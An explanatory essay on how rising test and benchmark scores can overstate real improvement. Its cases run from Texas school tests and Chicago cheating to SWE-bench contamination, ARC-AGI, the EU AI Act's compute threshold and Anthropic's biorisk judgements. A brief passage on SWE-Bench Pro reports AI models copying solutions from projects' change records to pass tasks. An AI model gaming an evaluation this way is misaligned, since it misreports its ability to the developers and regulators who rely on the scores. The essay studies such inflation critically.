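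In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's earlier data, puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months if growth is exponential, or a roughly sevenfold increase in a year.

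The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. In March 2026 the set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the best model could do nearly all of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model, Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to about seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the estimate fell because a few tasks can change it substantially.

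A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its record improves. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

Human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that one person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length in 80% of attempts, and for some long tasks it has only a researcher's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that shifts every horizon by the same proportion does not change the doubling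 time. The doubling time could be wrong if METR had hired stronger programmers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check. A good fit to past data is also of limited help with forecasts. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four growth curves fit the older data equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

Hours answer part of Michell's objection because they are real units with a true zero, so a 10-hour task does take a person twice as long as a five-hour one. But a model with twice the horizon doesn't necessarily have twice the ability, and every doubling isn't necessarily an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes.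 Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the speed of past progress on METR's chart may come from this flat stretch, but the latest horizons are well beyond it.

A single time horizon also measures a task's difficulty only by how long the task takes people. Results on METR's November tasks suggest that the need for judgement affects difficulty separately. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but an expert has to spend time checking whether an evaluation is useful. A research manager therefore can't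 infer how long a project a model could plan from its long horizon on work that a computer can check.

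## How much of a rising score is real improvement

When a school system or an AI company announces higher scores, its pupils or models may have become better at the subject or only at the test. The usual way to find out is to give a second test that nobody has a reason to prepare for. If scores on a test that carries rewards rise by 12 points, and scores on the second test rise by 4 points on the same scale, about 8 of the 12 points are *score inflation*:

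inflation = gain on the rewarded test − gain on the second test

The subtraction works only if both tests cover the same material. If the first is mostly algebra and the second mostly geometry, the scores of a class that has really learned algebra will look inflated. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. This does little harm if their effort on it stays the same from year to year, because the method compares gains, not levels.

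Chance affects this calculation more than it affects a single score, because the calculation combines four scores. Suppose an old and a new language model both score about 80% each time they are tested, and each of the four scores comes from a separate set of 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference between the two gains has a standard error of 1.8 × √4, or 3.6 points. That difference must reach about 7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so an 8-point difference would be only just large enough.

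Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, explains in Education Week (2008) why test scores become inflated. A test samples a subject much as a poll samples voters, and a poll misleads if a candidate campaigns only among the people in it. Similarly, teachers under pressure to raise scores have reason to focus on the material the test samples and neglect the rest. Koretz argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005) that matching the test to the curriculum does not prevent this.

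### The old test, four years later

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tried the method in a large, poor American school district that they had promised not to name. The district used one commercial test until 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Scores are in school years and tenths of a year, and the national average for the spring of third grade is 3.7.

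| Mathematics test | Median school |
|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, 1990 | 3.8 |

The official scores dropped in 1987 and then fully recovered. On the old test, however, pupils were now about four months behind the pupils of 1986. This does not necessarily mean they knew less mathematics, because the 1986 score was probably inflated too, and teachers had since stopped preparing pupils for that test.

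Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers gave some pupils another version of the new test, which didn't count either, the scores were within a month of the official ones. The results for reading were less consistent. Reading scores on the old test had also fallen about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school scored about the same on both tests.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, argues that the case against high stakes relies heavily on one unidentified district with unidentified tests. That is a fair objection to generalizing from the 1991 study, but later comparisons name the states. According to Education Week, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no rewards attached.

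### The Texas miracle

Texas had the most celebrated test-score gains of the 1990s. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how the state evaluated teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with those on NAEP, in standard deviations.

Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 on the state reading test and 0.13 on NAEP. By subtraction, more than half of the state gain was inflation. Black and Hispanic pupils gained as much as 0.49 on the state test, while students of color gained 0.15 on NAEP, so about 70% of the 0.49 gain would be inflation. The gap between black and white pupils shrank rapidly on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

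Some of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texan pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP, clearly more than pupils nationally, although they gained even more on the state test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how another RAND team had praised Texas for its NAEP results earlier in 2000. The two reports could both be right, despite seeming to contradict each other, because strong NAEP results don't rule out inflated scores on the state test.

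Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations of about 0.5. But a school's average on the state test was almost unrelated to its averages on the other tests. School averages on those other tests were closely related to each other, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. Twenty schools from one part of the state are a small sample, but the result is worrying because Texas used the state test scores to judge schools. A plausible explanation is that some schools spent far more time than others practising for the state test.

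Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared individual questions on the state test and NAEP to check whether the two tests measured the same things. Differences in skills and question format explained the larger state gains in fourth grade but not the trend in eighth grade. The eighth-grade results are therefore stronger evidence of score inflation. The fourth-graders may have improved at the particular skills in the state test, which would be a real gain but narrower than the state claimed.

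*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024 and found that state scores rose faster by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, down from 0.08 in earlier studies. This gap may not all be inflation, since states choose what their own tests cover. NAEP usually tests about 1,750 pupils for each subject and grade in a state, and the reliability of its two-year state trends is only 0.45, so more than half of the variation in them is error. A two-year comparison in one state can therefore easily mislead, and reardon and colleagues get better estimates by combining the two tests than by using NAEP alone.

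Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, support the view that a score justifies only the interpretations that have been validated. Evidence that a test measured mathematics well when nothing depended on it doesn't show that it still does once the state rewards schools for their scores, so the test has to be validated again under the new conditions.

### Cheating in Chicago

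Teachers can also raise scores by changing pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for this in the answers of Chicago pupils in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classrooms with two signs of cheating: a large jump in scores followed by little progress or a fall the next year, and a suspicious pattern of answers, such as the same block of answers on many pupils' sheets.

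Either sign can appear by chance, but both should rarely appear together in an honest classroom. In the simplest version of their method, where the two signs are unrelated in honest classrooms,

minimum number of cheating classrooms = N(both) − N × S × A

Here N is the number of classrooms, N(both) is the number with both signs of cheating, and S and A are the shares of honest classrooms with each sign. If each sign appears in 5% of honest classrooms, about 2.5 classrooms in a district of 1,000 should have both by chance. If 42 have both, about 40 of them probably cheated.

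Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. They consider this a lower bound because the method misses subtler help, such as extra time. Pupils in the suspicious classrooms lost most of their gains the following year, while pupils with equally large gains but ordinary answers kept most of theirs. After 1996, when Chicago began putting low-scoring schools on probation and holding back some low-scoring pupils, cheating rose sharply in classrooms with many low achievers but not elsewhere.

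Cheating probably explains only a small part of the city's rising scores. An earlier version of the research estimated that cheating occurred in about 2% of classrooms, and the Chicago Reporter's coverage of that version said cheating accounted for no more than a tenth of the gains. The later estimate would raise that share, but it would still be well below half unless scores in the cheating classrooms rose much more than the first analysis suggested.

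### The Flynn effect

Scores can also rise for decades without anyone treating the test as a target. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn collected 73 studies in which the same people had taken two IQ tests with norms from different years. They usually scored higher on the test with the earlier norms, which meant that the earlier reference group had done worse. Flynn calculated that the average American score had risen by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek later found a similar rate in data on almost four million people from 31 countries.

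Intelligence itself probably did not rise this much. At 0.3 points a year, the average person of a century ago would score about 70 on today's norms, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. The gains were also uneven. On the Wechsler test for American children, scores between 1947 and 2002 rose by about 24 points on questions asking what two things have in common, but only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. Flynn's example was a question asking what dogs and rabbits have in common. The best answer is that both are mammals, but a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Flynn argued that school and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories, a real change in how they think but not an increase in every mental ability.

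Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested this more formally in 2004 by checking for measurement invariance between generations. In five data sets, people with the same underlying abilities had different expected scores on some parts of the test depending on their generation. The rise in scores therefore could not simply be a rise in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. The general factor may explain why some people score higher than others in the same generation, but not why later generations score higher than earlier ones.

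Researchers have proposed better nutrition, longer schooling and smaller families as causes of rising IQ scores. In Norway, where nearly all young men once took an army test, scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found both trends among brothers, so the main cause can't be a change in which families had more children.

Publishers renorm IQ tests to keep the average at 100. On 20-year-old norms, the average would be about 106, and 0.8% of people would score below 70, compared with 2.3% on new norms. A new edition can therefore nearly triple the number of children who score below 70 without any change in the children. Tomoe Kanaya and colleagues found in 2003 that American pupils with scores near 70 lost an average of 5.6 points when schools retested them on a renormed test.

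### A cutoff for reliability

Psychologists have a target of their own when they report how reliable a questionnaire is. The most common measure is *Cronbach's alpha*, named after the same Lee Cronbach who helped to introduce construct validity. Alpha estimates reliability from a single sitting by checking how well the items agree with each other. If the items have equal variances,

α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

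where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. With an average correlation of 0.30, a questionnaire of five items has an alpha of 0.68, and one of six items has an alpha of 0.72.

Those two questionnaires are almost equally reliable, but many researchers would call only the second acceptable, because the usual minimum is 0.70. According to a student guide quoted in *Mapping psychometric statistics to words*, most dissertation committees will want to see at least that. A researcher who gets 0.68 can drop the item that agrees least with the others and calculate again. If that item fit poorly partly by chance in this sample, the new alpha will be too high, for the same reason that the best of many test scores usually is.

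In *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach’s Alpha Values at .70*, Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) looked for a surplus of values at the 0.70 cutoff in three collections of published alphas: more than 30,000 from journals of the American Psychological Association, more than 89,000 from research on work and organisations, and more than 67,000 from a database of psychological tests. They found a clear surplus that justifiable ways of building a questionnaire could not explain. Researchers may have adjusted their questionnaires until they reached the cutoff, or journals may have been less willing to publish results below it. Readers can't tell from the surplus which particular values are inflated.

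A high alpha can also be accurate and still be weak evidence of quality. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 items in two groups of ten, and items correlate at 0.30 within a group and not at all between groups. The average correlation is 0.14 and alpha is 0.77, which is above the cutoff even though the questionnaire measures two unrelated things. Panayides, in *Coefficient Alpha*, found the same problem in real educational data when a test had enough items. Schimmack complains that psychologists sometimes present reliability as evidence of validity.

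Dropping items can even make a questionnaire worse while raising its alpha. If the only item about sleep in a depression questionnaire correlates weakly with the others, dropping it will make the questionnaire more consistent, but the shorter version will miss a common symptom.

### New questions and a popular leaderboard

AI researchers began using the two-test method by writing new questions to match an old benchmark. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 grade-school math problems to match GSM8K and checked that people found the two sets about equally hard. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The leading models at the time showed little or no drop, so contamination did not explain their high scores.

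LiveCodeBench, also from 2024, sorted programming problems by date and found that some of DeepSeek's models did markedly worse on problems published after the models came out. This is strong evidence of contamination because the models could not have seen the later problems, although scores can also fall if the later problems are harder.

These comparisons mostly measure how inflated a score is at a given time, not how much of a gain is inflated. On the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for instance, scores fell, but newer models kept their gains over older ones.

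Hiding the questions doesn't prevent every kind of score inflation. LMArena ranks models by visitors' votes, so there is no answer key to memorise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors above the average. If each score had a standard error of 5 points, Meta would gain about 10 points from luck alone. In practice the versions differ, so picking the one with the highest score also finds a better model. LMArena replied that any developer could test several versions. That reply addresses the complaint about fairness better than the one about accuracy, though votes collected after a model's release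 would gradually correct a lucky score.

A higher score shows real improvement for users only if the version tested is the one they can use. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena. The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when the site added it.

### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix bugs reported in 12 open-source projects. The model sees the bug report and the code but not the tests used to check its fix. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts for each, and released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says OpenAI wanted reliable scores partly because it used them to judge the risk posed by its models' ability to act independently.

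The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

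About a third of the 138 problems had tests that were too strict. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. Nearly a fifth had tests for things the model had not been asked to do. In one of these, the original programmers had fixed three faults together and the tests covered all three, but the model got a description of only one.

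OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed, and these are more likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, so a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that, so the slow rise to 80.9% is poor evidence that progress in programming had slowed.

Contamination, by contrast, raised the scores. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. For one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, so this figure does not measure inflation, but contamination could explain a rise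 of that size.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5 had the correct repairs and tried different prompts to draw out memorized material, while another model checked that the prompts did not give too much away. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced repairs or exact details from some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number.

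OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had a commercial reason to retire a test on which Anthropic held the best score, but it had also created the test and found contamination in its own model. Others can easily check the flawed tests. The audit did not establish how much contamination had raised any model's overall score.

### The replacement

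OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 in one, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the tasks that an automatic check had flagged. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable as written.

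If 30% of the tasks were broken, about 512 were sound. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, or about 69. Models could also have guessed what a hidden test required or known the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

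OpenAI found less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. The weak tests alone can't explain a rise as large as 57 percentage points. Models almost certainly improved, but the benchmark can't show exactly how much. A project's maintainers might still reject code that passes the tests.

### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, are designed to make preparation less useful by giving every task its own rule. In the first two versions, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that changes one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved about half of the tasks in the first version but, in May 2025, only 3% in the second. Chollet's team had designed the second version to be harder, so this drop does not measure score inflation.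 By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on the second version.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with games that come without instructions. A player has to explore to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, verified the perfect score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

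Memorised answers probably don't explain such a rise, because ARC Prize tests models on unpublished games. Developers can still train models on the published games or on similar ones they write. A model trained this way would really be better at working out unfamiliar games, but it might not be better at working out an unfamiliar office or laboratory.

The 29.7 points between Astra's two scores are also a real difference in performance. A setup determines, for example, how a model receives information and keeps track of what it has tried, and someone who uses Astra with the adapted setup gets the benefit. But the 100% should not appear on the same chart as scores from the standard setup, because a change in the setup would look like a change in the model. The chart would also rank Astra above Fable 5.2, which scored higher when both models used the standard setup.

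### Telling improvement from preparation

Preparing for a test can also improve the skill it measures. A teacher who raises state scores by teaching fractions well has also taught pupils mathematics. Further tests can show how far a gain extends. Evaluators could give a language model new problems in the same format, then problems in a different format, and then a piece of real work. If the model gains 12 points on the original benchmark, 10 on new problems in the same format and 3 on problems in a different format, most of its improvement is real but narrow.

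The second test is useful only if it stays free of pressure to raise scores. Once developers know which new problems buyers will look at, they have a reason to prepare for those as well. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a cleaner substitute for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. NAEP has less of this problem because it gives no scores for individual pupils or ordinary schools, so teachers have little to gain from preparing a class for it.

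A benchmark can also understate improvement. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had little room left to rise, and flawed tests rejected some correct repairs. Scores on the Remote Labor Index started low, and the best one rose about sixteenfold in just over a year. Someone who looked only at the six-point rise on SWE-bench Verified could easily have concluded that AI agents were hardly getting better at useful work.

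## Whether a score or a person's judgement should decide

A score with known flaws may still be a better basis for a decision than an expert's opinion. The best evidence comes from studies that compare a formula's predictions with a professional's for the same people. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

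In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical predictions with those of professionals. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the statistical method did at least as well in all of them. They had by then collected 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a study for one side only if its advantage was at least about as large as the difference between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. Formulas did better in 64 studies, professionals did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The professionals had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the formulas' average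 advantage at about 10%.

A formula can use people's impressions. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, hospital staff rated 343 patients on 30 items, including vague judgements about character, and a fixed scale added up the ratings. The scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of patients. Psychiatrists who discussed each patient at a conference were correct for about 45%. The difference came largely from how the two methods combined the information.

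Part of a formula's advantage over a human judge comes from its consistency. Suppose a formula's predictions correlate at 0.50 with the outcome, and a judge gives each fact the same weight as the formula does, but 30% of the variance in the judge's predictions comes from mood, tiredness and other random factors. The judge's predictions then correlate with the outcome at 0.50 × √0.70, or 0.42.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But professionals who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to treat too many cases as exceptions.

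### What a better prediction leaves open

A formula can beat human judgement and still predict the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals needed to know how ill each patient was, but the program predicted the cost of treatment as a proxy. It might have predicted costs more accurately than a doctor would, but hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the black share of patients chosen automatically for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

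Meehl's comparisons also depended on having outcomes to check. Burgess, for example, could find out who had broken parole. When nobody can observe the outcome, or it hasn't happened yet, nobody can test whether the formula or the expert predicts better. Even an accurate prediction doesn't determine the cutoff, since someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

### IQ and the death penalty

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, but largely left the states to decide how to apply the rule. Alabama's courts require defendants to prove that they have an IQ of 70 or below and serious difficulty with everyday skills, and that both began before age 18.

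Suppose a defendant scores 73 on a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.95. The standard error of measurement is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 66 to 80. If true scores follow a bell curve around 100, there is about a 9% chance that the defendant's true score is 70 or below. A state that executed everyone who scored above 70 would therefore execute some people whom *Atkins* protects.

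Florida used such a cutoff until *Hall v. Florida* (2014). Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, and the state's courts refused to consider other evidence of disability. The Supreme Court ruled that Florida had treated the score as conclusive when experts would not, and had ignored its margin of error. Three years later, in *Moore v. Texas*, the Court applied the same reasoning to a score of 74 with a range of 69 to 79. Because the range went below 70, the Texas court had to consider how well Moore functioned in daily life.

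Neither ruling explained how to combine several scores, which was the question in the US Supreme Court's *Hamm, Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith had confessed to a murder during a robbery in 1997. He took five IQ tests. On the first two, in 1979 and 1982, he scored 75 and 74. He got 72 in 1998, shortly after the murder, and then 78 and 74 on tests in 2014 and 2017, according to Good Morning America's *Supreme Court narrowly spares intellectually disabled murderer execution*. Alabama suggested several ways a court might combine them:

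| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Overlap of the three error ranges in the court's opinion | 72 to 75 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.85 | about 73 |

The composite is lower than the average because fewer people score this low on five tests than on one. All of these methods put Smith above 70. Using only the bottom of the range for his lowest score would have put him at 69, but the appeals court said it had not used such a rule and that no court may use one.

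The trial judge called it a close case and looked at other evidence, including Smith's school records and testimony from his family. Alabama's expert thought the pattern of Smith's results suggested a learning disability, while two experts for Smith thought he was intellectually disabled. None of the three had combined the scores by formula. The judge found that Smith was intellectually disabled, and the appeals court agreed.

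In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without deciding how courts should treat several scores. Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices, and the other four dissented, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. The ruling for Smith stands, and he will spend his life in prison.

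Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, pointed out that nobody had argued for these methods at the trial and that both sides agreed no single formula was required. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that a defendant's life would now depend on which expert a judge happened to believe. Meehl's evidence partly supports this complaint, because experts who weigh everything in their heads are often inconsistent. But in Smith's case, no later event, such as a parole violation, could show whether the formula or the judge was right.

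The specialists also disagree about how to read low scores. Alito cited research suggesting that a person's higher scores are the better guide, because not trying can make a score too low but not too high. An association of disability specialists answered that when all the scores are low, the true score may be even lower, and attributed this to regression to the mean. But regression to the mean usually implies that the true score is closer to the population average, since extreme scores tend to be partly luck. The association's claim makes more sense if it refers to a composite score, which can be lower than the average of the scores it combines. Old norms can also make a score too high, as the Flynn effect showed.

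### College admissions

Universities can check their predictions, at least for the students they admit. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and high-school grades. The counsellors had the same information, plus other test results, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

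Most American universities stopped requiring the SAT or its rival, the ACT, in 2020. The immediate reason was that the pandemic had closed test centres. Many critics also wanted to end the requirement because scores rise with family income and richer families can pay for coaching. The University of California stopped considering scores altogether, although a faculty task force had found that they predicted first-year grades there better than high-school grades did.

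MIT restored its testing requirement in 2022, saying scores helped it judge whether applicants could manage its compulsory mathematics and physics. Dartmouth followed in 2024 after four of its professors studied its own students. They found that SAT scores alone accounted for about 22% of the variation in first-year grades, and high-school grades alone for about 9%. They also found that applicants from poorer backgrounds were withholding scores that would have helped them. A score of 1,400 was below Dartmouth's average but could be remarkable for the applicant's school, and admissions officers would have taken that into account.

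Researchers at Opportunity Insights, a Harvard group that studies social mobility, found a similar pattern at several highly selective colleges. Students who scored 1,600 on the SAT had first-year grades 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students of similar background who scored 1,200. The difference in first-year grades between those with high-school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 was less than 0.1 points.

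These findings give such colleges good reason to consider scores, but not to base decisions on them alone. If a score accounts for 22% of the variation in students' grades, the typical error in predicting a student's grades is still √0.78, or 88%, of what it would be without the score. Data from selective colleges also understate how well high-school grades predict performance, because nearly everyone there had excellent ones. The same problem, range restriction, complicates studies of job applicants. Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark followed graduates of Chicago's public schools, a much more varied group, and found that high-school grades predicted who would finish college far better than ACT scores did.

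Grades can become inflated too. In November 2025 a working group at the University of California, San Diego, reported that about one in eight new students lacked high-school mathematics skills, even though many of those in the university's most basic mathematics course had excellent school grades in the subject. The group blamed several things, including pandemic disruption and the loss of test scores, so we can't tell from its report how much a test requirement would have helped.

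By the end of 2025, seven of the eight Ivy League universities had restored a test requirement or announced that they would. They are unusual among four-year colleges, more than 2,000 of which did not require scores from students applying to enter in autumn 2026, according to FairTest, a group that campaigns against heavy use of such tests. Many of these colleges admit most applicants, so they have less need to distinguish between strong ones.

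### Computing power as a sign of risk

The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for how dangerous it might be. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then meet extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents.

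A common estimate of the computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 18 trillion tokens it would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ and cross it, although the two models would probably be about equally dangerous.

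Computation is a practical proxy because developers can estimate it before training begins, and regulators don't have to agree on which benchmark measures danger. Its main weakness is that training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would miss the new model.

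The Act therefore treats the number as a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It may consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, as well as how independently it can act and what tools it can use. The Act presumes a large impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. The Commission can change the thresholds as the technology changes.

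### When a model has passed the tests

AI developers set their own risk thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to build known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need in order to develop new ones. A model that might cross either threshold needs stronger safeguards.

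*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes how Anthropic put stronger protections around Claude Opus 4 in 2025 before it was sure they were necessary. Anthropic now treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the harder decisions concern CB-2. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

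By then the automated tests were no longer enough to decide the question. In its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model had exceeded the company's benchmarks on two tests relevant to CB-2. On one, a test of predicting and designing biological sequences, the model's average score was above the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists. Anthropic described the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, and relied on the judgement of experts who had tried to use the model for dangerous work. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, overestimated its plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a leading expert.

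Two of the three chemists gave the model's help a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2 with a standard error of 1, and with only three ratings, the 95% confidence interval is wider than the whole scale.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed the threshold. But it criticised Anthropic for relying on perhaps fewer than ten experts for this judgement and for disclosing no independent check of it. It also estimated that the human specialists in the sequence test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the comparison may have understated the model's ability.

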